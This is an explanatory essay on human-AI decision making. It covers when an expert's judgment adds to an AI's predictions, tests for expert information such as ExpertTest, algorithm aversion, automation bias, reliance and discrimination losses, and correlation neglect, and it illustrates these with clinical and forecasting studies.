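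Independence matters even more if you don't know how good one of the forecasters is. Byun and Wilder study a person who doesn't know exactly how accurate an AI's predictions are and wants to be sure of gaining from them. If she knew the full statistical relationship between both judgments and the outcome, any information that wasn't redundant would help her. Without that knowledge, she can still guarantee an improvement if the AI is somewhat informative and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with her own. If the errors are positively correlated, she can be sure of gaining only if her own judgment is noisy enough, or the AI informative enough, to make up for the correlation. The same reasoning applies to someone who starts with the AI's prediction and wonders whether to listen to a person.

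In their data, the errors of people and GPT-5 models were positively correlated, at about 0.22 for the survey experiments and 0.96 for ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. I wouldn't put much weight on the second figure, because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51, about twice what someone would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the instructions. When they asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments, the model's own mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But the correlation between its errors and people's fell to −0.34, and the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. The difference is small, and no other prompt they tried made the correlation negative. Still, the model became slightly more useful to combine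 with people even though it was less accurate, and the same could be true of a human expert working with an AI.

### Why a useful doubt may not justify an override

A person who estimates a house price can adjust the AI's figure by any amount, but someone who overrides a yes-or-no answer has to reverse it. They can therefore know something useful about the AI's errors and still be unable to improve on its answers by overriding any of them.

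Suppose an AI diagnoses 100 patients with 80% confidence each time and misdiagnoses 20 of them. An expert overrides 30 of the diagnoses, correcting 12 errors and introducing 18, so accuracy falls from 80% to 74%.

The AI correctly diagnosed 18 of the 30 patients whose diagnoses she overrode (60%) and 62 of the other 70 (roughly 89%). Someone who knew this pattern could lower the AI's confidence to 60% when she disagreed and raise it to 89% when she didn't.

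The Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of probabilities, measures how much this would help, with lower scores being better. With 80% confidence in every case, the score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.160. With the adjusted probabilities, the 30 disputed cases have an average score of 0.240 and the other 70 about 0.101, so the overall score is about 0.143. If the pattern holds for new patients, the AI is not efficient relative to this expert.

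Overriding the AI lowers expected accuracy even on the diagnoses she disputes, because each reversal replaces an answer that has a 60% chance of being right with one that has a 40% chance. Her doubts are a good reason to lower the AI's confidence from 80% to 60%, but an override makes sense only if the diagnosis has less than a 50% chance of being right. If the loss is the number of wrong diagnoses, the added value is zero, and an ideal user would follow the AI for all 100 patients. If the loss is the Brier score, the added value is about 0.017.

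Her doubts could be worth acting on in other ways. Suppose the hospital can settle any diagnosis with a test that costs 1, and a wrong diagnosis costs 4. With the AI alone, testing a patient would save only 0.8 on average, so the hospital doesn't test, and the 20 errors cost 80. If it instead tests the 30 patients whose diagnoses she disputes, it pays 30 for the tests and 32 for the eight errors that remain. The total falls to 62, even though the same doubts made things worse when she used them to override the AI.

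*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general rule that, as long as people keep any answer they and the AI agree on, their final decisions are more accurate than the AI's only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where they override it. The paper then examines seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and gave a final answer. In four, the final answers were less accurate than the AI's. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the counts in the paper, compare how often the AI was wrong overall with how often it was wrong when clinicians disagreed with it and kept their own diagnosis.

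| Task | AI accuracy | Final accuracy | AI wrong, all cases | AI wrong, overridden cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 77% | 20% | 46% |
| ECG | 70% | 66% | 30% | 41% |
| Bleeding in colonoscopy videos | 83% | 78% | 17% | 39% |
| Lesions in capsule endoscopy | 81% | 80% | 19% | 49% |

The overrides failed in all four studies because fewer than half of them corrected an error. In the MRI study, 202 of 440 did. But if clinicians had overridden the AI at random, only 20% of their overrides would have fallen on errors. In every study, the AI was wrong more often in the cases clinicians overrode than it was overall, and in three of the four it was wrong more than twice as often.

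These figures are only suggestive. If an AI also reports its confidence, its confidence may have been low in the cases that clinicians overrode, and the overrides would then add no new information. The equation for efficiency avoids this problem by comparing cases with the same prediction, as in the example where the AI was always 80% confident. The AIs in these four studies were also simulated, and clinicians may find artificial errors easier to spot than a real model's.

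## Information the expert has and the AI lacks

Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema in the next week. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. The example goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. *The Value of Context* opens with a version by the surgeon Atul Gawande, who adds that no formula can cover the infinite range of such exceptional events.

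Meehl mostly favored formulas over expert judgment. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* quotes his remark that no other controversy in social science had so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction". The studies showed that even simple algorithms often predict better than experts. Meehl also warned that people too often think they have found an exception like the broken leg.

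A real broken leg justifies an override because it means the man almost certainly won't go, and the formula doesn't account for it. Most of what experts notice is weaker evidence, like a cold. If the formula gives the man a 90% chance of going, a cold might lower it to 75%, and someone who bets against the formula every time he has a cold will lose three times out of four. Judges and hiring managers who override too often may be making this mistake. The cold is still a good reason to lower the estimate, and so were the doubts of the expert who disputed 30 of the AI's 100 diagnoses.

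### Two experts with the same accuracy

Alur and colleagues give a numerical version of their example of an inaccurate expert who has useful information. The outcome is Y = X + U + noise, where X is a random number between −2 and 2, U is a random number between −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The algorithm gets only X and predicts that Y will equal X, the best possible prediction without U. The expert observes both X and U, but uses only their signs. The expert's prediction is the sum of +1 or −1 for X and +1 or −1 for U, plus a random error with a variance of 1.

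The algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Rescaling the expert's guesses in the best possible way would reduce their error only to 1.92.

Her guesses can still improve the algorithm's predictions. Someone who knows X can subtract the part of her guess that comes from X. The remainder is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of U, plus her random error. Adding a quarter of that remainder to the algorithm's prediction lowers the mean squared error from 1.33 to about 1.21. Averaging her guess with the algorithm's prediction would raise the error to about 1.42.

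Now imagine an expert who ignores U. She guesses +1 or −1 from the sign of X and makes the same kind of random error. Her guesses are useless to anyone who has the algorithm, yet her mean squared error is 2.67, the same as that of the expert with valuable information. Comparing each expert's accuracy with the algorithm's therefore cannot show which of them has valuable information.

### How ExpertTest works

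Alur and colleagues designed a statistical test, called ExpertTest, that can distinguish these two experts without anyone having to measure U. It has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Calculate the loss from the expert's actual predictions, such as the number she got wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions, so that each case gets the prediction she made for the other one. Calculate the loss again, and repeat the whole shuffle many times.
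4. Count how often the shuffled predictions do better than the real ones (ties count half the time). If this rarely happens, conclude that the expert has information that is not in the inputs.

The test works because an expert who relies only on the inputs has no basis for treating two cases with identical inputs differently. If she gives them different predictions, which case gets which is a matter of luck, so swapping the predictions is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. If she knows something more, her predictions will tend to fit the cases she made them for, and swapping them will tend to raise the loss.

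In simulations of the example with X and U, the test detected the expert's extra information 94% of the time when it paired cases on X. When it paired them on both X and U, the expert had no extra information, and the test gave a false positive 3% of the time.

The pairs have to be closely matched. In another simulation, the expert had no extra information, and there were only 500 cases, each with three continuous inputs. When the researchers forced all of the cases into pairs, the test wrongly detected extra information every time. The expert's predictions reflected differences between the paired cases' inputs, so swapping the predictions raised the loss.

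### Patients with identical scores

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple rule with nine inputs that gives points for things like low blood pressure, a fast pulse and a history of liver disease. Scores run from 0 to 23, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

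The researchers treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the physicians' decisions with rules for admitting everyone above a certain score.

| Rule | Share of patients admitted | Accuracy | Admitted, among patients with a bad outcome | Sent home, among the rest |
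|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 0.53 | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule was right in 79% of cases and the physicians in 55%, but the physicians were trying to avoid missing anyone in danger, not to maximise accuracy. That rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with about 1% for the physicians. The rule that missed as few patients as the physicians did was right in 53% of cases, so the physicians' low accuracy reflects their caution more than a lack of knowledge.

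ExpertTest then compared 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in two. It made no difference in the other 956, because the physicians had made the same decision about both patients or both patients had the same outcome. If the physicians had relied on the nine inputs alone, the 44 pairs where swapping changed the number of errors should have split about evenly, and a split of 42 to 2 would be as unlikely as 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

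The physicians' caution doesn't distort this result, because any swap that changes the number of errors either adds one missed patient and one unnecessary admission or removes one of each. The count is the same however much worse the physicians think it is to miss a patient than to admit one unnecessarily.

The physicians may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this, and the hospital's records may not either, but a physician can ask the patient.

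The result may exaggerate what the physicians knew, for two reasons. First, admitted patients can get an urgent procedure more easily, so the decision to admit could have helped cause the outcome it was supposed to predict. At these hospitals a specialist usually made the later decision about procedures, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Second, if a patient was sent home and then went to a hospital in a different network, the data recorded the physician's decision as correct. These problems would have to explain a great many of the 42 pairs to overturn the finding.

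The score is also easy to beat, partly because it sorts laboratory values into a few broad bands, while a physician can read the exact numbers. Alur and colleagues therefore also matched patients as closely as possible on the exact values, and 36 swaps increased the errors while six reduced them. The matches were not exact, so this evidence is weaker, but the broad bands don't seem to account for most of the physicians' advantage. A model with access to the whole health record might still have captured much of that advantage.

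The test shows that the physicians had extra information, but it doesn't measure how much that information improves predictions. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* measured this by predicting outcomes for 724 of the patients with and without the physicians' decisions. Including the decisions lowered the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The physicians admitted 86% of patients, so a decision to admit reveals little about any one patient. The improvement might have been larger if each physician's own estimate of the risk had been available.

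### Missing inputs and poor use of inputs

An expert may be able to predict an AI's errors because the AI lacks relevant information, or because it has the information and uses it badly. A hospital can correct poor use of information by training a better model on the same data, but retraining can't make up for information missing from that data.

Suppose a model estimates risk from age and blood pressure. It gives a 20% risk both to an 80-year-old with normal blood pressure and to a 40-year-old with dangerously high blood pressure. A doctor who knows only the same two facts about each patient correctly judges that the younger one is in more danger. She has no contextual information, but she can still predict that the model's estimate for him is too low.

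Pairing cases with identical inputs would never reveal this, because the two patients have different inputs and wouldn't be paired. The test can detect only missing information. No model, however good, can separate patients who are identical on every input it uses, so a doctor who can separate them must be using other information.

Pairing cases on the AI's output detects either failing. The two patients have the same predicted risk, so the test would compare them and show that the doctor can tell them apart. It could still miss her knowledge if her judgments helped with some patients who share a prediction and misled equally with others. Pairing on the output is also the right comparison for testing epistemic efficiency, because the equation for efficiency holds only if a person's judgment adds nothing once you know the AI's prediction.

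Alur and colleagues also ran the test on 1,000 pairs of patients with the same Glasgow-Blatchford score, and 36 swaps increased the errors while three reduced them. This result alone would show that the score wasn't efficient relative to the physicians, but not whether they had extra facts or only made better use of the nine that went into the score. The pairs with identical inputs show that extra facts were at least part of the explanation.

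In one study of chest X-rays, the experts and the AI models had the same inputs. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to judge whether each of 500 X-rays showed a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists saw only the images, without the clinical history that often helps them. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well.

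All eight models gave a positive diagnosis for 148 of the X-rays. The reported error rates imply that 42 of these diagnoses were wrong. The three radiologists rejected 18, 20 and 8 of the 42 wrong diagnoses, and 17, 29 and 7 of the 106 correct ones. Each was therefore more likely to reject a diagnosis when it was wrong, even though they had no information that the models lacked.

As in the four studies of clinicians' failed overrides, these rejections were informative but not reliable enough to justify overriding the AI. The models were wrong in 28% of the 148 cases and 46% of the time when a radiologist rejected their output, so overriding them whenever a radiologist disagreed would have corrected 46 errors and introduced 53.

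Two features of the study may make the radiologists look better than they were. The "correct" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share with them habits of reading X-rays that are unrelated to the state of the patient's lung. The comparison also left out the models' confidence, which might already have reflected some of what the radiologists noticed.

### Cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart

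Pairing cases on identical inputs quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Even with nine inputs, most of them yes-or-no or grouped into broad bands, 2,893 of the emergency patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. X-rays can't be paired this way at all, because no two are identical. Pairing on one model's output is much easier, but the result applies only to that model, and the expert might add nothing to a slightly better one.

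*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* offers a compromise. Researchers first choose a class of models, such as all the ones a hospital could realistically use. They then divide the cases into groups within which no model in the class can usefully predict which cases will have which outcome. Within each group, the covariance between any model's predictions and the outcomes must be at most a small number, α. The cases in such a group are indistinguishable to the class of models, even if their inputs differ. The 148 X-rays are a simple example, because all eight models gave all of them the same diagnosis.

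If an expert's predictions still track the outcomes within a group, she has something to add to every model in the class. Call her predictions H, as before, and suppose that both they and the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Without her, the best available prediction is roughly the group's average outcome. Fitting a straight line to her predictions reduces the squared error by

Cov(Y, H)² / Var(H)

Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 × Cov(Y, H)². No model in the class can improve on the group average by more than 2α, so the line based on her predictions beats every one of them by at least 4 × Cov(Y, H)² − 2α.

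Suppose an expert expects a bad outcome for half of the patients in a group, and it happens to 60% of those patients and 40% of the rest. The covariance is 0.05, so her predictions reduce the squared error from 0.25 to 0.24. This gain is small, but if α is close to zero, none of the models could have achieved it.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* applied this method to the emergency patients. The models were decision trees with up to three yes-or-no questions in a row about a patient's inputs or score, and the method sorted the patients into seven groups. The physicians' decisions were still informative within groups, so the physicians knew something that no such tree could have extracted from the data.

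This finding would have been stronger with a richer class of models, as an experiment that Alur and colleagues reanalysed shows. People looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The models used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best model was right 72% of the time, and the most accurate group of participants 67%. The participants' guesses still helped predict success within every set of photographs that decision trees with up to five questions could not tell apart. But the participants saw the whole photograph, and their guesses might have added nothing to a model that could process the image itself.

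### Scores computed from wrong data

An AI can also lack information because the system that feeds it data is faulty. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether reports of possible child abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that estimates the risk to the children on a scale from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown to workers with the ones the tool should have produced.

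Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. When the correct score was high enough to make investigation the default, they were about as likely to send a case for investigation no matter how low the displayed score was.

Workers corrected scores that were too high less consistently than scores that were too low. The tool labeled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating them. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label, and 57% of those labeled by mistake. At lower scores, they showed little sign of correcting overestimates.

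Most of these comparisons treat the corrected score as the standard, but it is also only a prediction. The families' outcomes are a more independent check. Among investigated cases in the same band from 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers seem to have been right to worry more about the families whose risk the tool had underestimated.

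The workers had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. If they gave their own reading of the case some weight, their decisions would have differed from the score most often when it rested on bad data, even if they didn't realise the score was wrong. The researchers suggest that this information and experience contributed to the results, but they studied past decisions and couldn't vary either factor to check.

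A repaired tool would have produced better scores without the workers' help, so the study doesn't show that they knew anything a working version would have missed. It is decent evidence that the version they used wasn't efficient relative to them. Researchers who tested the tool on clean data would not have found this. Such tests may also overlook inefficiency in other systems whose human overseers add little in ordinary cases but notice when something has gone wrong with the data.

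### Supplying the missing information

If an expert has information that an AI lacks, the AI's developers could try to add it to the inputs. For example, a hospital could ask every patient about blood thinners and record the answer for the model. This is often a good idea, but it doesn't show that the existing AI is efficient. An AI with new inputs is a different system, and whether it is efficient relative to the same expert is a separate question.

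*The Value of Context* gives a theoretical reason to think that more data can replace an expert's sense of what is relevant. In its model, an algorithm gets a large, fixed set of facts about everyone. A human evaluator can take in fewer facts but can learn different ones about different people, as a doctor does by asking questions. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of tailoring the facts shrinks to zero as the number of possible facts grows, even if the human learns whichever facts benefit the person most. More facts mean more ways to choose a revealing set, but any given set moves the estimate less on average, and the second effect is stronger.

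Someone who wants an accurate evaluation should then prefer the algorithm. If the human can learn 10% of the facts and the algorithm 90%, this holds with as few as 14 facts, given mild conditions on the person's preferences.

The theorem assumes that people have no idea beforehand which of the additional facts matter or how. A broken leg doesn't fit this assumption, because everyone knows it makes a trip to the cinema unlikely. The paper acknowledges that context can keep its value when people know the role of certain facts in advance, or when only a few facts matter and a person can reveal all of them. It also leaves out information that only the human can obtain. The result is therefore a good argument against relying on an interviewer's hunches about which details might be important, but it has little bearing on an expert who has a fact the algorithm cannot get and knows why it matters.

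Language models weaken Gawande's point about exceptional events. A conventional formula needs an input for broken legs and enough past examples to estimate their effect. A language model can read in a doctor's note that a patient has broken a leg and use general knowledge to infer the consequences, even if no one anticipated the problem. A model that reads a patient's full notes should therefore miss fewer such facts than a score with nine inputs, so we can't assume the emergency-room result applies to it.

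But notes contain only what someone has written down. If no one asked about blood thinners, a model that reads the entire file still won't have the answer. The person writing the notes is often the expert whose judgment the AI is supposed to make unnecessary. A model that read radiologists' reports, like those Guo and colleagues found informative, might become efficient relative to the radiologists who wrote them. If the hospital then concluded that the radiologists had nothing to add and stopped employing them, the model would lose the reports that had made it efficient.

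Full notes also make the two failings harder to separate. No two patients have the same notes, so researchers can't pair patients on identical inputs. They can still pair patients to whom the model gives the same risk and check whether physicians can tell which is at higher risk. If physicians can, the model isn't efficient relative to them, though the result is harder to interpret if they can't. To find out why physicians can distinguish these patients, researchers could give some physicians only the notes and let others examine the patient as well. If physicians with only the notes improve on the model's predictions, they must be making better use of the same information. If only those who examine the patient can improve on the predictions, the notes most likely left something out.

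## Too little deference, too much, and deference in the wrong cases

Suppose an AI makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 100 patients and gets 80 right. A doctor has noticed something that makes her doubt 16 of the diagnoses, and 12 of those 16 are wrong. If she overrides only those 16, she corrects 12 errors and introduces 4, so accuracy rises to 88%.

She could easily lose this advantage through an integration error, a mistake in how a person weighs an AI's prediction against their own judgment. The table compares the best use of her doubts with three such errors.

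| | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of her doubts | 16 | 12 | 4 | 88% |
| Algorithm aversion | 50 | 15 | 35 | 60% |
| Automation bias | 2 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Poor discrimination | 16 | 3 | 13 | 70% |

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice more than its accuracy warrants. A doctor with this aversion overrides the 16 diagnoses she has good reason to doubt, but also 34 others, nearly all of which were correct. Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than it deserves. With this bias, the doctor overrides only two diagnoses, so almost nothing she knows affects the final answers. With poor discrimination, she overrides as often as she should but picks the wrong patients, perhaps because she reacts to how unusual a case looks.

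### People who have seen an algorithm err

The best-known evidence of aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, participants forecast how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Some participants then saw how their own forecasts, the model's or both had turned out for 15 students, while others saw no results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

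The model was the better choice in every condition of every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the task about MBA students, and 90–97% larger when ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the experiments, 741 participants saw both the model's forecasts and human forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even those 610 generally chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

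Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among people who had seen only the model's. The human forecasts had larger errors, but seeing them led to a clear drop in confidence in human forecasts in only one of the four experiments that tested this.

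Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to have found the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the true weight), and let them revise their guesses. Participants who were told the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it on average, and those who were told it came from other people moved 30%. Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction showed similar gaps. In a version of the airline task, 66% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own, and 88% preferred it to another participant's.

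The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in the earlier experiments, people who hadn't seen the model's results preferred it or were roughly indifferent. People can also trust an algorithm more than they trust a stranger and still not trust it enough. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people. An average of that many guesses deserves nearly all the weight, but participants moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward the advice.

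Experts may be more likely than the public to give advice too little weight. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and advice to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and the public made more accurate forecasts among people who received algorithmic advice. The comparison covers only three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. But radiologists have also given an AI's predictions too little weight, a mistake called automation neglect.

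### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is hard to demonstrate, because an unbiased person may also accept a lot of wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. But a person who can't tell which of an accurate AI's answers are wrong does best by accepting all of them, including the errors. If an AI that gives yes-or-no answers is efficient relative to her, she should accept every wrong answer it gives, so a high rate of accepting wrong advice could even result from the AI's efficiency.

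One way around this is to use an AI that deserves almost no trust. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, on questions that it almost always answered wrongly. They had a financial incentive to be accurate and could decline to answer, but the advice made them less willing to say "I don't know".

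Participants may not have known how bad the model was at these questions. If chatbots had usually given them good answers, following this one could have been a reasonable mistake. They still gave the advice more weight than it deserved, and the experiment shows how deference can hide what people knew. Someone who would have said "I don't know" justifiably doubts any confident answer. Once she adopts the model's answer, a researcher who sees only her final response can't tell that she had that doubt.

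Much of the recent work on language models is about people who defer too much, but these experiments can't establish that the typical error has changed direction since 2015. The type of AI that researchers choose largely determines which error they can find. Dietvorst and colleagues' model was always the better choice, so participants could only err by trusting it too little. In the 2026 experiments, the advice was almost always wrong, so almost the only possible mistake was to trust it too much.

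Other evidence is mixed. Logg and colleagues found people favouring algorithms several years before ChatGPT. In the more recent diagnostic trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, so they probably deferred too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that in the few studies of reliance on language models, people have mostly been asked to judge whether factual statements are true. Those studies are limited evidence for any claim about how the direction of the error has changed.

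Language models may have made it harder to tell good advice from bad, whether people tend to defer too much or too little. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that the models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, and that the models use the same voice in every field, including ones where users can't check the answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as finding that explanations can increase people's reliance on a language model, and that first-person expressions of uncertainty can reduce it. Sources seem more useful, because they help people reject wrong answers.

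### How often, and in which cases

Guo and colleagues distinguish deferring at the wrong rate from deferring in the wrong cases. They start with the cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, because when the two agree, no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes this. They define the reliance level as the share of these disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI.

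The method then compares four scores. The baseline is the score of the AI or the unaided person, whichever is better. The benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case. The third is the best score anyone could get at the person's actual reliance level, by following the AI in exactly the right cases. The last is the person's actual score. The available gain is the benchmark minus the baseline, and the shortfall splits into two parts:

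reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) / available gain

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) / available gain

One of the experiments they reanalysed, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), used questions from a law school admission test. The AI answered 65% of its 20 questions correctly, and people in a pilot study answered 67% correctly. About 100 participants in each condition saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and in some conditions they also saw an explanation.

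The following numbers are invented, but they resemble that experiment. Out of 100 questions, the AI and a participant would both give the right answer to 45 and the same wrong answer to 15. They disagree on the other 40, and each is right on 20 of those. Following either one on every question gives a score of 65. Someone who could always tell which of them was right would score 85, so the available gain is 20 points.

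The participant follows the AI in 22 of the 40 disagreements. At that rate, her best possible score is 83, which she would get by accepting all 20 of the AI's right answers and two of its wrong ones. Her reliance loss is therefore 2/20, or 10%. Of the 22 AI answers she actually accepts, 14 are right, and of the 18 answers of her own that she keeps, 12 are right. Her score is 71, so her discrimination loss is 12/20, or 60%. She captures the remaining 30% of the gain.

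She could also fail without changing how often she overrides. If only ten of the 22 AI answers she accepted were right, and only eight of the 18 answers of her own that she kept, she would score 63, worse than the AI alone. Her reliance loss would still be 10%, so advice to trust the AI a little less would barely help her.

Guo and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the real data. Participants followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but the reliance loss was very small compared with the discrimination loss. Explanations didn't help much. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes the same problem in other research, where explanations made people follow advice more often but didn't help them tell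 correct advice from incorrect advice.

The discrimination loss may be overstated, though, because the main analysis tends to set the benchmark too high. Its rational decision-maker knows which question is being asked, and with only 20 questions in the data, that comes close to knowing whether the AI got it wrong. Participants could not have known that in advance, so part of the loss may reflect information they didn't have. Discrimination was also the larger problem in the more cautious version of the analysis, so the ranking of the two losses is more credible than their exact size.

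Each participant in the experiment also worked either with the AI or without it, not both, so the human answers in the reanalysis had to come from different people than the final decisions it scores. The available gain therefore describes what a typical unaided person could contribute, and any particular participant might have known much more or much less.

### Errors that ignorance would also produce

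Integration errors can make an expert's overrides fail even when she knows something useful, but they don't show that she does, because people who know nothing useful can make the same errors. A doctor with no insight into the AI's mistakes who overrode 16 of the 100 diagnoses at random would, on average, correct about three errors and introduce about 13. The table's last row shows the same record for a doctor who knew a great deal.

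Dietvorst and colleagues' participants may have been both averse to the model and unable to improve on it. They had the same eight facts about each MBA student as the model. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.16 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.53 for the model's, so they were wrong to reject the model. If their forecasts also had a correlation of about 0.3 with the model's (0.16 divided by 0.53), the best linear combination of the two would have given the participants' forecasts no weight.

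The split into reliance loss and discrimination loss doesn't show why overrides failed either, because both losses are shares of the available gain. In the hotel-review experiment, human judgments could barely improve on the AI, so the available gain was close to zero and even a modest shortfall would be many times larger. A large discrimination loss there doesn't mean people wasted valuable knowledge. Researchers have to show that the available gain is clearly above zero before they blame failed overrides on wasted knowledge.

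The other information researchers need depends on the type of error. When a person overrides too often, the record may already contain it. The averse doctor's accuracy fell to 60%, but the AI was wrong in 30% of the diagnoses she overrode and only 10% of the ones she accepted. If the same gap appeared among diagnoses that the AI gave with equal confidence, it would show that she knew something the AI's output didn't reflect. Researchers could also limit her to 16 overrides, which she might use on the diagnoses she had the best reason to doubt.

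Dietvorst and colleagues' main measure can't reveal such a gap, because participants made a single choice for all ten students. But participants also each made a forecast for every student before seeing the model's. Those forecasts could show whether people had anything to add to the model's forecasts, whichever forecasts they chose to base their pay on.

A person with automation bias rarely overrides the AI, which leaves researchers too few overrides to analyse, so they need her judgment from before she sees the AI's. But asking for it can change how she uses the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. They found that people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss, but a slightly higher discrimination loss, than people who saw the case and the AI's prediction together.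 People's first predictions are good evidence of what they knew, but how often they then overrode the AI is weaker evidence of what they would do in a job where no one asks for a prediction first.

Poor discrimination is the hardest to interpret because it can look exactly like ignorance. Guo and colleagues point out that people may misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own. Giving people better information about the AI can help to distinguish these two errors. In the hotel-review experiment, people who learned the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap explaining each prediction, although the two groups had similar reliance losses.

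In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 participants to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000. Most participants had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its predictions, while others also learned its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or how often it was right about similar people. Each kind of added information improved participants' accuracy, and the last two also helped them tell when to trust the AI.

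This doesn't show that the participants knew anything the AI lacked, since they may just have doubted it whenever it reported low confidence. But Behzad and colleagues also recorded how often people followed the AI when it was wrong with high confidence, separately from when it was wrong with suitably low confidence. If people reject confident errors more often than equally confident correct answers, they must be using something other than the confidence score. The 40 paid predictions included only four confident errors, so a convincing test would need many more.

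## Double counting evidence that the person and the AI share

Someone who knows how accurate she and an AI each are can still combine their judgments badly if she doesn't know how much evidence they share. Suppose 20% of patients who get a chest X-ray at a clinic have pneumonia, and a certain shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4. A radiologist who sees the shadow multiplies the odds by 4, which gives even odds, or 50%. An AI detects the same shadow, finds nothing else relevant, and also reports 50%.

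The AI's prediction gives her no new evidence, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she will multiply the odds by 4 again and end up 80% sure because of a single shadow. This mistake, called correlation neglect, is treating two judgments as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

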